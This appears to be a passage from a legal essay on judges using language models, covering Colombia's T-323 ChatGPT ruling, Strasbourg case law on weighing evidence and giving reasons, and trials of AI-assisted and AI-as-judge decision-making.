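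Suppose a judge in a tenancy dispute asks a language model whether a surveyor's report reveals a serious health hazard. The model answers yes, but the landlord has pointed to a paragraph in the report that suggests the opposite. If the judge adopts the answer without looking at that paragraph, the landlord is in nearly the same position as Terra Woningen. If the judge reads the paragraph, compares it with the rest of the report and still agrees with the model, the judge has weighed the evidence, and any mistake is an ordinary error of fact. Constant agreement with the model therefore does not by itself prove that a judge has failed to weigh the evidence, but it is a reason for suspicion, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

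The analogy with *Beaumartin* and *Chevrol* is weakest on whether the judge was bound, which was the strongest point in those cases. France conceded that the Conseil d'État had to follow the minister, whereas no law obliges a judge to follow a chatbot. A government would say that a judge who copied a chatbot's answer kept full jurisdiction and used it carelessly, and Trechsel's objection fits that defence well. *Terra Woningen* answers it, but only narrowly. The case was decided by a single vote, and the district court had announced a legal position, that it should not examine the findings. A judge who pastes in a model's reply usually takes no position at all and would insist, if asked, that the question had remained open.

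To succeed, an applicant would have to persuade the Court that the right to a tribunal is breached when a judge could have examined the point and did not, as well as when the judge believed that examining it was not allowed. The case law offers some support for this. *Chevrol* refers to a tribunal that "had, or had accepted" sufficient jurisdiction, which emphasizes what the court did with its powers. *Van de Hurk* also affirms the duty of due consideration on which Górski bases his argument for human judges, but it does not require a detailed reply to every argument and leaves most of the assessment of facts to national courts. A complaint that the judge skimmed the file would fail, but a complaint that the judge never considered the decisive evidence, because a model had already supplied the finding, would have a fair chance.

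A second difference is that a commercial chatbot does not belong to the executive or to either party. The minister in the French cases belonged to the executive, from which a tribunal must be independent, and the Court relied on this in *Beaumartin*. The difference would remove only part of the complaint, because the Court's reasoning in *Terra Woningen* rests on the district court's failure to examine the facts and does not mention independence.

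Pressure that falls short of a legal duty is harder to classify. A court administration might require judges to explain in writing why they depart from a model's recommendation, but not why they follow it. Judges would still be legally free to disagree, but agreeing would take less work. *Van de Hurk* suggests that an applicant would need evidence of the requirement's effect, because the Court attached no weight to the farmers' 2 per cent success rate.

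A legislature might also try to use Martens's argument to avoid the problem by writing the model's output into law. A statute could make a disability benefit payable when a certified system scores a claimant's needs above some level. The score would then have the same role as the gas company's refusal, and a judge who accepted it without reviewing it would be applying the statute. The majority in *Terra Woningen* rejected this reasoning where the national rule was ambiguous. It is uncertain whether it would do so where the statute was clear, since national law largely determines which facts are relevant. But the benefit is meant to depend on the claimant's needs, and a court that could never hear evidence about them would examine very little of the dispute.

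### The Colombian judge and ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court has ruled on a case in which a judge consulted an AI model on his own initiative. The case was brought through the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) gives the claimant and her son the pseudonyms Blanca and Emilio. Emilio is autistic and was receiving psychological, occupational and speech therapy. Blanca, who was raising him alone in extreme poverty, asked their health insurer to waive its charges and pay for transport to the sessions. The insurer replied that autism was not in itself the kind of mental disability the exemption covered, and that no doctor had ordered the transport.

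A municipal court ruled for the boy in December 2022, and the insurer appealed with the same arguments. On 30 January 2023, two months after the public release of ChatGPT, a circuit judge upheld the ruling. He found that the charges were a barrier to care and that the insurer had not shown that the mother could afford the costs. He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", and copied into the judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, along with its replies.

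He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from the charges for therapy, whether courts should grant *tutelas* in such cases, whether the charges are a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. The first, third and fourth replies began with "yes". The second said that a *tutela* was likely to succeed if the claimant proved the harm, but that each case depends on its facts. The first reply based the exemption on Law 1753 of 2015, whereas the Constitutional Court later based it on two other statutes and a decree. The last reply said there were favourable precedents but named none.

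The Constitutional Court at first passed the case over, but took it up in June 2023 after two of its own judges and the national ombudsman insisted. The chamber questioned the circuit judge and sought views from engineering faculties, civil society groups and OpenAI. In March 2024 it had the reporting judge's staff put the same questions to ChatGPT to compare the results. The chamber was unsure whether a judge or an AI had decided the appeal, and whether the reasons in the ruling were genuine or came from the model's inventions.

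It examined them under three guarantees of due process. In a summary, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers Colombia's courts, explains how each applies to AI. The guarantee of the natural judge is at risk if an AI takes the judge's place or if a biased tool undermines the judge's independence and impartiality. The guarantee of a reasoned decision is at risk when a judge overlooks something the model made up. Under the guarantee on evidence, the judge must decide which evidence to admit and what it proves, and may not leave either task to a machine. A ruling that an AI makes without a judge's own assessment is invalid.

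In August 2024 a chamber of the Corte Constitucional let the circuit judge's ruling stand, holding that ChatGPT had not replaced him, essentially because he had reasoned and decided the case before he used it. The chamber relied on the order of his judgment, which stated his thesis, the constitutional rules, a precedent on similar facts and his solution before turning to the questions he had put to ChatGPT. He had also testified that he decided first and that the tool only saved drafting time. The chamber criticised him for including information that was not entirely accurate and, although he had disclosed the questions and replies, for explaining too little about the tool and his reasons for using it. It did not fault him on privacy, since he had entered no personal data.

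The chamber extended Emilio's transport to all the medical appointments his condition requires and told the insurer to make clinics respect the exemption, because clinics had kept asking his mother to pay. It also urged all Colombian judges to use AI tools with care and laid down twelve principles, among them transparency, verification, human control and the "non-substitution of human rationality". It gave the Consejo Superior four months to publish guidance on generative AI and ordered it to circulate the judgment to every court and continue training judges.

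Under the principle of non-substitution, only the judge may interpret the facts, assess the evidence, give the reasons and make the decision. Part of the chamber's guidance is based on the weaknesses of ChatGPT 3.5, a general tool with no special training in Colombian law. A judge may ask tools of that kind what the law is, but not how to resolve a case. The chamber called its criteria a first approach, to be reassessed as the technology changes. That description suits the guidance based on the tool's weaknesses better than it suits the principle of non-substitution.

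### Decided first, consulted afterwards

The chamber's reasoning is appealing because the model could not have settled the facts, the law and the result if the judge had already done so. But the holding fits poorly with the chamber's own guidance, which forbids asking a model how to resolve a case. The judge asked whether courts should grant *tutelas* in such cases, which is very close to that, and the question did no harm only because the judge asked it late.

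Timing is also an imperfect guide to whether a judge weighed a model's answer or deferred to it. A judge who consults a model on the first day, then reads the file and tests the reply against it, has still decided the case. The Strasbourg Court expressly allows courts to consult a ministry before they rule. A judge can also form a view in five minutes and let a model supply all the justification. That judge decided first, but the ruling may not satisfy the duty to give reasons. If the replies could have changed the Colombian judge's mind, he had not finished deciding when he asked. Otherwise, they served no purpose in his decision, and he added inaccuracies to a sound judgment without any benefit.

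It is also hard to prove whether the judge consulted the chatbot before or after reaching his decision. Judges write up their conclusions after reaching them, and anyone can put the chatbot's contribution at the end, even if they used it earlier. The judge testified about the order, but he had the most to lose from a different answer. Repeating his questions in 2024 could help assess the quality of the replies, but not establish when he first asked for them. Time-stamped drafts and the chat history would have been better evidence.

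Other facts support the chamber's conclusion better than the sequence does. The questions contained no facts about Emilio or his mother, so the model had no evidence to assess. A human judge had already reached the same result at first instance, and the insurer had offered nothing new on appeal. Most importantly, the ruling is adequately supported without the pasted text. ChatGPT's first reply addressed the insurer's argument that autism did not qualify for the exemption, but the judge did not need to decide that point because he had his own ground for the ruling, the family's poverty.

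This suggests that a better test than the order of events is whether the judgment, with the model's text removed, still answers the points that decide the case. A reader can apply this test to the judgment itself, without knowing when the judge did what. It would probably separate the Colombian ruling from the nine Chilean ones, which might have few reasons left without the pasted reply. The test fails if a judge paraphrases a model's conclusions, because there is then no text to remove. The Colombian judge had marked every borrowed line, and without those marks the Constitutional Court would probably never have had a case to examine.

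## What experiments show about judges who review AI output, and about AI as judge

Most rules on AI in courts require a human being to make the final decision. Colombia's principle of non-substitution is one example. This requirement protects litigants only if the judge weighs the AI's output, as the Strasbourg Court expected French judges to weigh a minister's opinion. Researchers have begun to test whether judges do this, and have also tested how language models perform in the judge's place.

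*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), a paper on how to design trials of human review, distinguishes between a judge's default decision, which the judge would reach unaided, and the recommended decision, which follows from the tool's prediction. Automation bias pulls the judge towards the recommended decision, more strongly in some cases than in others. When the two decisions coincide, a judge who checked everything and a judge who checked nothing make the same ruling. Their rulings differ when the tool is wrong, so the most useful figure is how often people follow wrong output. No trial with sitting judges appears to have reported this figure for language models.

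### What judges did with risk scores

The older evidence concerns statistical scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. American courts give judges the score and leave the decision to them. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results, which are mostly disappointing. A 2019 analysis pooled 22 studies covering more than 1.4 million people and found that courts locked up slightly fewer people after they introduced scores. The effect disappeared once the analysts removed the eleven studies with a risk of statistical bias. Virginia gave sentencing judges scores in 2002, hoping to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. The overall incarceration rate did not fall, because judges followed the scores for some groups of defendants more than for others. Preliminary data from a randomised trial in Dane County,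 Wisconsin, showed little effect on judges. In another trial, in Polk County, Iowa, some bail decisions became more lenient and others harsher, but reoffending did not change.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that this evidence does not suggest over-reliance. It cites one study in which the scores' influence declined over time. Fikfak's warning that people may dismiss a machine's recommendation without considering it therefore has more support here than her warning that they may approve it without checking.

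These findings probably have little bearing on chatbots. A risk score is a single number, given without reasons, that a judge can weigh against their own impression of the defendant. A chatbot's draft has findings, authorities, reasons and a result, in the form the judge has to produce anyway. A judge can ignore a score without extra work, but a judge who ignores a draft has to write the decision themselves.

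### A chatbot for 1,559 judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes the largest trial of generative AI in a court system, which took place in Pakistan. The researchers and the country's Federal Judicial Academy built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 128,000 rulings and 943 statutes before it answers, and links its citations to the source text. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, roughly half the national total, to three groups. The largest group, 1,197 judges, received the chatbot and six 90-minute classes on using it in judicial work. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

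Judges who took the tailored classes sent about 212 more prompts each than judges without access, compared with 25 more for those who had the chatbot and the general course. Districts with a larger share of trained judges also closed more cases. At the median share, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent, and appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell very slightly.

The effect on speed is credible, although it rests on a single year of court records after the first classes. The evidence on quality is weaker, because many losing parties never appeal and data on how higher courts treat these rulings will take years to arrive. The researchers also had GPT compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the training. GPT picked the later ruling as the better one in about 59 per cent of comparisons for the trained judges and 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani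 lawyers agreed with GPT on about 71 per cent of the pairs they checked, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the measure still relies on one language model to grade prose that another helped to write.

The chat logs are the most direct evidence of what judges delegated. Nearly 60 per cent of the prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. About a fifth asked the chatbot to write or edit text after the judge seemed to have settled the outcome. Another fifth asked for the substance of judging: which decision was right, the reasoning for it, or a whole order with little input from the judge. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use the tool as an autonomous decision-maker. That is fair for most of the prompts but generous for the last fifth, which judges wrote despite a Supreme Court warning to verify the output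 and preserve human oversight.

A fifth of prompts does not necessarily correspond to a fifth of rulings, because a judge may ask for a proposed outcome and reject it, or send ten such prompts about one difficult file. The trial did not track whether judges used individual answers in their judgments, so it cannot show how often a judge adopted a wrong one.

The experiment does offer some evidence on what helps. Compared with the general course, the tailored classes led judges to use the chatbot more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to invent an answer and the judge has more trouble checking it. The classes also seem to have encouraged judges to decide first and then have the chatbot carry out the decision. Withholding JudgeGPT might not have kept AI out of the courts. In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the judges without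 access to it described themselves as frequent users of generative AI.

### Checking a recommendation against the file

A smaller American experiment measured accuracy directly, using default judgments, which a court gives to a claimant when the defendant does not respond. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-4.1 for debt cases in California. For each of seven legal requirements, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support the recommendation. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each twelve real cases, with ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group worked with the assistant and the others without it.

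Students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26 per cent faster. On six of the seven requirements they did at least as well as the assistant alone, so they were probably not just copying it. But average accuracy doesn't show how many defects went unnoticed, and that is the error that hurts an absent debtor most. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant caught slightly fewer real defects than those without it on two requirements (16 of 24 faulty addresses instead of 18, and 13 of 17 unproven balances instead of 14), but more on a third (18 of 19 inconsistencies instead of 11). These numbers are too small to show that the assistant made anyone less vigilant, but they are a reason to count missed defects separately in any larger trial.

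The assistant quotes the file because explanations alone can mislead. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. In their design, the explanation directs the reader back to the document to verify the claim. Nielsen and colleagues ran an experiment with 206 law students, who finished about 30 per cent faster, with no measured loss of quality, when an AI system highlighted the important passages of a legal complaint. One-sentence AI summaries made no difference.

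None of these trials made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The best evidence for that safeguard comes from outside the law. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that discouraged quick agreement with the AI, including one that asked people for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones. A court that adopted this practice should therefore expect complaints from its judges.

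The students had ten minutes for each case, while staff at the court may have as few as four, and automation bias tends to vary with workload. A four-hour study cannot show whether people stop checking after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court to find out.

Human review without AI is not a high standard to beat. The researchers audited 100 default judgments that the court had granted and found that four should not have been granted and 37 needed corrections first. In a further sample of 100 requests, six had serious defects, but the court had rejected none on the requirements in the audit. A government could cite these figures to argue that AI had improved the review. That argument would be stronger politically than legally, because the test under Article 6 is whether a court meets the right to a tribunal, not whether it performs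 better than before.

Reviewers with the final word can still miss serious errors. According to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, misstated outcomes and allegations nobody had made.

An applicant in Strasbourg could use this research to argue that a judge's signature is weak evidence of review, and that a state which relies on human control must provide the time, training and access to sources that make it possible. The research could not prove that a particular judge failed to examine a particular case. In *Van de Hurk* the Court drew no conclusion from the farmers' 2 per cent success rate, and an average from an experiment on other people would be even further removed from the applicant's case. Similarly, a government could use good trial results to show that its system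 can produce real review, but the applicant could still show that it had not done so in their case.

### The same appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

Experiments on AI as judge avoid the problem of reliance because nobody reviews the AI's output. The best known experiment reuses a design by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. They asked 31 US federal judges, and later 91 law students, to decide a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted the defendant of aiding the crimes of an army he supported. The question on appeal was whether that offence requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes.

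Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed to reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Only the precedent was supposed to matter legally, but the judges gave it little weight and were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. The students largely followed the precedent.

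Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times for each of the four versions. The model could not process the whole file at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs, compared with about two thirds of the judges. The gap was widest when the defendant was also sympathetic, in which case the model upheld every conviction and most of the judges reversed. The defendant's character had no significant effect on the model's decisions. The model's stated reasons always matched its result, whereas three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result.

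GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did, but it still upheld the conviction in roughly three out of four runs when the precedent pointed to reversal. The precedent changed its rate of upholding the conviction by about 22 percentage points, a smaller change than among the students. The judges went against the precedent, upholding more convictions when it favoured reversal. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so upholding the conviction was not necessarily an error.

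Posner and Saran do not accept that the model is the better judge, because the same reasoning would make law students better judges than professionals. They suggest that a judge who departs from a rule to avoid an unjust result may be doing the job properly, so the model's formalism, its habit of applying legal rules whatever the consequences, could be a weakness. They would consider AI for low-stakes disputes that rules can settle mechanically, subject to review by human judges.

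Their argument from the students is weaker than they suggest. Students, or a model, could be better than judges at applying a precedent on paper within an hour and worse at everything else a judge does. The sample of judges was also small, and one unusual appeal is weak evidence about ordinary litigation.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

A second experiment used a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case in which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed the damages. Kansas capped compensation for pain and suffering at 250,000 dollars, while Nebraska would have allowed the full 750,000. In some versions, a firm rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, a flexible standard called for the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both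 parties lived.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran this case 200 times on GPT-5. The model chose the legally expected answer every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but some older models did no better than chance. The judges applied the cap less often than the law required, and Posner and Saran suspect that many wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation.

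In half of the experiment, it is unclear which decisions were mistakes. The flexible standard lets a judge weigh several connections, so a judge who chose the place of the accident may have been using discretion that the law granted. The firm rule allows no such discretion, yet only about a third of the judges applied the cap when the rule required it and the plaintiff was the sympathetic party. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues, so they may do better in court. Even so, the results undercut any argument for human judges that depends on their applying clear rules more reliably than current models do.

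### GPT 5.4 on Strasbourg's own cases

Górski used free expression as an example of what AI cannot judge, because courts must sense how much exaggeration a society tolerates. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT 5.4 on such cases. They gave the model the facts and national law as set out in recent Strasbourg judgments under Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. The model had to assess the complaint and predict whether the Court had found a violation. It worked in one setting without guidance on method, in another with an expert's description of the steps, and in a third with the Court's own guide to Article 10.

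On the 22 cases in the final comparison, the model matched the Court 82 per cent of the time without guidance and 77 per cent with either kind of guidance, a difference of one case. Answering "violation" every time would also have scored 77 per cent, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the model is competent. Three senior law students compared the model's analysis with the Court's. They found the expected steps in nearly every answer and gave average scores of about 4 out of 5 for how the model handled them. The expert's description improved the model's reasoning but not its predictions.

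Raina and colleagues call the analyses complete in structure but shallow in substance, which is harsher than those scores suggest. However, the factual paragraphs that the model relied on overlapped by only about half with those the Court cited, which supports their view. The test was also easier than real adjudication, because the Court had already sorted the facts after hearing both sides. Some of the judgments may have been in the model's training data. Twenty-two cases from one article are too few to settle the matter, either for this model or for the stronger ones OpenAI has since released.

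### Putting the same case twice

Litigants would have an obvious grievance if they learned that running the software again would have produced a different winner. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked several models which of two parties should win in a set of hypothetical disputes. Some models gave conflicting answers to the same question in up to half of the disputes, even with the randomness setting at zero. Other researchers cited in the paper found that small changes in wording could change a model's answer to a legal question.

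Those models date from 2024, and GPT-5 did much better, giving the expected answer all 200 times. It also gave the expected answer every time when Posner and Saran reworded the prompt to tell it that it was in an experiment. But a careful reader could find the answer to the accident case. Models are more likely to give inconsistent answers when the arguments are balanced, which is when a judge is most needed.

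The role that a prompt assigns can also affect a model's answers. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character when it had the role of a judge, even after Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account. The defendant's character did affect its answers when they asked it to evaluate the trial judgment as a legal scholar. A court that used such a system would have to fix the wording of the prompt in advance, and that choice could favour one side, which raises a question of impartiality.

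A model can be consistent and still be wrong. In the accident case, an older model, GPT-4.1, applied the flexible standard as expected in every run but never applied the firm rule as expected, perhaps because it always preferred the state where the parties lived. The Strasbourg Court does not require perfect consistency from human courts either. In *Nejdet Şahin and Perihan Şahin v. Turkey* (2011), the Grand Chamber accepted that different courts will sometimes reach conflicting results, and asked whether the national system could resolve deep and lasting conflicts. A government could try to defend an AI system whose results vary on the same basis, but human judges who disagree can each give a reason for the difference, while two runs of one model on the same file may differ only by chance.

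### What a good score would prove

If a state set up an AI court, high scores on difficult legal questions, like GPT-5's, would be evidence of the technical competence that *Ástráðsson* requires of judges, but not of moral integrity. Such scores would not make a tribunal "competent" under the American Convention, because even a system with perfect scores would lack jurisdiction without a statute authorizing it.

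The experiments also test only part of a judge's work, because the models did not have to establish the facts. GPT-4o received a statement of agreed facts, GPT-5 received another judge's findings, and GPT 5.4 received the Strasbourg Court's own account. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that more legal training data will not help a model establish whether someone was at a given place and time. Judges must also rule when the evidence is inconclusive, by applying the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unproven. A model that instead chose the more likely story could reach a plausible result and still decide against the wrong party. Trial courts spend much of their time on these questions, and a litigant whose case turned on two conflicting witnesses would learn almost nothing from GPT-5's perfect score.

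## Reasons: who must give them and what they must contain

A judge who believes one witness and disbelieves another normally has to explain why in writing. The Strasbourg Court derives this duty from the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention, and the Inter-American Court derives it from the "due guarantees" in Article 8(1) of the American Convention, though neither treaty mentions it. Writing is the part of a judge's work that language models take over most easily, and the Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT partly to write. Whether that is acceptable depends on who must give the reasons and how good they must be.

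### A verdict from one judge, reasons from two others

Silvo Cerovšek and Štefan Božičnik were tried separately in Slovenia for stealing timber from other people's land. Cerovšek said that he had felled only his own trees. Božičnik said that he had mistaken a boundary and, on a second charge, that the owner had let him cut trees in exchange for wine. The same judge, A.K., sitting alone, tried both cases and heard the defendants and witnesses in person. In the summer of 2007 she convicted both men orally and gave them suspended sentences of six and seven months. Both announced at once that they would appeal, so she had to write out her reasons within thirty days.

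The trial judge never wrote her reasons. She retired, and the court lost both files and reconstructed them in 2010. Two judges who had taken no part in the trials then wrote the reasons from the reconstructed files. One of them rejected the testimony of a man who had helped Cerovšek, calling him biased because he worked for Cerovšek, although she had never seen him testify. Slovenia's Supreme Court saw no harm in this. In its view, only the verdict affected the men's rights, and written reasons existed so that a higher court could review it. It considered that unconvincing reasons would only give a defendant a better chance on appeal.

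In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. Reasons help the accused to appeal, but the Court held that they also prevent arbitrariness, because one safeguard is a judge's "awareness that he or she has to justify his or her decision". They give the accused and the public confidence in the result, and they can reveal a judge's bias. Reasons could not serve these purposes here, because Judge A.K. had never written down what persuaded her, and the hearing records did not show that she gave any reasons orally. The later texts, written without her input, could not make up for that.

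The Court added that the judge's impression of the witnesses and the two accused must have been an important, perhaps decisive, part of the case, and that she should have addressed it in her reasons. It did not accept her retirement as an excuse, because she must have known the date in advance. Even if her absence had been unavoidable, the only remedy would have been a retrial. The appeal courts did not repair the defect, because they upheld the convictions without hearing any of the evidence themselves. The Court awarded each man 5,000 euros for non-pecuniary damage.

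Part of this reasoning depends on witnesses and would carry little weight in a dispute about the wording of a contract, but the part about awareness applies to any case. A judge who expects to write down objective grounds has a motive to test a hunch before acting on it. Some judges say an opinion "won't write" when trying to justify a result shows them that it was wrong. A language model can produce respectable grounds for almost any result within a minute, and a judge who knows this has lost most of that motive.

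A government would reply that a judge who uses a chatbot has not retired, and that the grounds become the judge's own once the judge has read, corrected and signed the draft. This does differ from the Slovenian case, but how much the difference matters depends on when the result became final. Judge A.K. had announced her verdicts before anyone wrote the reasons, so the reasons could not change them. A judge who announces a conviction and then prompts a model for grounds is in nearly the same position as the court that asked two people uninvolved in the case to justify her decision. If the result and reasons come out together, a judge who finds the draft unconvincing can still decide the other way, and reading it critically serves some of the same purpose as writing it. The Colombian circuit judge in T-323 would have no difficulty on this point, because he had set out his own grounds before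 he pasted in the chatbot's replies.

### What a transcript leaves out

In *Cutean v. Romania*, the Strasbourg Court had already considered a judge who decided a case that another court had heard. Romania's Court of Cassation heard the accused and all the witnesses over eleven months, and the case then moved to a Bucharest district court for legitimate procedural reasons. A single judge there convicted him without hearing him or any witness give evidence. The appeal court refused his request to rehear three witnesses whose testimony he disputed.

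The Strasbourg Court found a violation because transcripts "cannot compensate for the lack of immediacy in the proceedings". It reached this finding although it saw no sign of bad faith, and although the district judge had the transcripts, had heard the lawyers' closing arguments and had read the accused's written observations. The Court allows a new judge to take over when the previous one cannot continue. The new judge can rely on transcripts for witnesses whose credibility nobody disputes, but should hear other important witnesses again.

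A model that assesses testimony from a transcript is, at best, in the same position as the Bucharest judge. *Cutean* would be a serious obstacle to letting it decide criminal cases alone, even if one accepted that software could be a tribunal. More likely, a judge who did hear the witnesses will ask a model which of them was credible, or have it draft that part of the judgment. The Court wanted Judge A.K.'s reasons to include the judge's observations of the witnesses, and a model has no access to such observations unless the judge types them in. Without them, its passage on credibility will either leave them out or make them up.

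The psychology behind this rule is open to doubt. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled some 200 studies and found that people told lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Judges may therefore learn less from a witness's manner than the Strasbourg Court supposes. But the Court's account of immediacy also includes the accused's chance to confront a witness in front of the person who will decide, which better lie detection by machine would not replace. The rule has developed in criminal cases, and it gives no ground for objecting to a model summarising documents in a civil dispute.

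### Judges have always had help with drafting

Many courts would fail a requirement that judges write their own reasons. American judges commonly have law clerks, often recent graduates, write first drafts, and registry lawyers at the European Court of Human Rights prepare drafts of its judgments. A defender of AI drafting can fairly ask why a court may use a recent graduate but not a model with more legal knowledge.

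The best authority on assistants is *Iancu v. Romania* (2021). Romania's High Court had dismissed Iancu's appeal against a conviction for aiding and abetting fraud. The presiding judge retired just after the deliberations, so the president of the High Court, who had not sat in the case, signed the judgment in her place. Iancu complained about the signature, but a chamber of the Strasbourg Court unanimously found no violation.

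The Court's reasons matter more here than the result. It noted that the same bench had examined the evidence and decided the appeal. An assistant judge who took part in the hearings and deliberations had drafted the reasons, as national law provided. The president had signed for a colleague, stating this beside her signature, and the remaining judges had signed for themselves. The president had no influence on the outcome. The Court also observed that European states have no common rule requiring every judge to sign. According to the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the chamber left open whether the principle of immediacy was relevant to a signature at all.

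*Iancu* therefore supports drafting by someone other than the judge, but it offers little support to a court that has a chatbot draft the reasons and a judge sign them. The Court treated the signature as close to a formality. Iancu was protected because the drafter knew from the deliberations why the judges had decided as they did. In *Cerovšek* the drafters did not know this, and the Court found a violation.

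This leaves open whether clerks may draft from the file without attending the deliberations, as is ordinary practice in many places. The Court has not treated that practice as a breach in itself. Presumably it assumes that the judge has told the clerk the grounds, or will reject a draft that does not match them. If a judge gives a model the findings, the authorities and the reasons for preferring one side, and then checks the draft against those instructions, it is hard to see why using the model would be a breach when using a clerk is not.

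The comparison between models and clerks no longer holds when the judge supplies only the result. A clerk given only the result still has to read the file, and may tell the judge that the evidence points the other way. A model's output can include such an objection too, but the judge can remove it with another instruction, and nobody else will know it existed. A clerk also owes the court confidentiality and loyalty, and can later explain where a sentence came from.

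Having a clerk also does not guarantee that a person wrote the draft. The federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi who withdrew faulty rulings in 2025 explained the errors in letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October. In New Jersey a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and in Mississippi a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both documents reached the public docket before the usual review.

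### The arguments a court has to answer

In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), the Strasbourg Court found a violation and held that courts must indicate the grounds of their decisions with sufficient clarity. A military court had convicted a Greek air force officer of disclosing secrets about a missile project, and he had five days to appeal. The judgment read out in court did not show the judges' grounds, and by the time he received the full record weeks later, he could no longer add to his appeal. On this view, courts give reasons so that the losing party can use them to appeal.

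Two years later, a dispute over a bar in Madrid made it clearer how much reasons must contain. Eusebio Ruiz Torija had rented the bar since 1960, and in 1988 his landlord sued to evict him for installing gaming machines that belonged to a third party. Ruiz Torija denied any breach and argued that the claim was also out of time under a fifteen-year limit. He won at first instance, but the appeal court ordered his eviction without mentioning the time limit.

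In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the Strasbourg Court repeated that courts need not give a detailed answer to every argument, and that the extent of the duty varies with the kind of decision. But Ruiz Torija's argument that his landlord had sued too late was clear and backed by evidence, and the landlord had to lose if it was right, so it needed a specific and express reply. Without one, nobody could tell whether the appeal court had rejected the argument or forgotten it. Spain replied that the argument was hopeless because gaming machines had been legal only since 1977. The Court declined to rule on whether the argument was good. It also refused Ruiz Torija the nearly 30 million pesetas he claimed, because it could not guess what the appeal court would have decided if it had answered the argument properly.

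On the same day the Court decided *Hiro Balani v. Spain* (1994), in which a Japanese watch company wanted Rita Hiro Balani's Spanish trade mark struck off the register. She relied on an older mark of her own, registered in 1934, but Spain's Supreme Court did not mention it. The government pointed out that the same court had rejected the same argument a year earlier in another case between the parties, so she could not have doubted the answer. The Strasbourg Court held that the Supreme Court still had to address her argument.

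Under that holding, a court could not rescue a thin judgment by later producing a chat log that showed the model had considered the missing argument. The Court reasoned similarly about pre-trial detention in three Dutch cases that it decided together (European Court of Human Rights, 2021). The government argued that the hearing records showed the judges had discussed the issues thoroughly. The Court replied that the records showed what the parties had argued, but only a reasoned decision could show why the judges had kept the men in custody.

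The Inter-American Court sets much the same standard. In *Chaparro Álvarez and Lapo Íñiguez v. Ecuador* (2007), which concerned two men detained on drug charges, it described reasons as the outward expression of the justification that led to a conclusion. In *Apitz Barbera and Others v. Venezuela* (2008), it held that the duty to give reasons is one of the "due guarantees" of Article 8(1). Reasons must show that the court considered the parties' arguments and examined the evidence, but again they need not answer each point in detail. The victims were judges whom a disciplinary body had dismissed for an "inexcusable" legal error without explaining why it was worse than an ordinary difference of opinion about the law. A state that dismissed a judge for citing material invented by a chatbot would owe the judge the same kind of explanation.

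AI drafting might well improve compliance with these rules. A model that has the pleadings can list every argument and write a reply to each, which overworked judges often fail to do. Ruiz Torija would probably have received a reply to his argument about the time limit. Until recently, a judgment that set out the parties' arguments in detail and answered each one was also good evidence that somebody had read the file, but it is weaker evidence when a model can write the replies. Judge Bernhardt, the lone dissenter in both Spanish cases, thought that an international court should intervene only when it is more or less obvious that a national court ignored an essential argument. With AI drafting it may never be obvious, because the text will address the argument whether or not a judge considered it. A Court that checks only for missing replies will therefore not detect that a judge ignored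 an argument.

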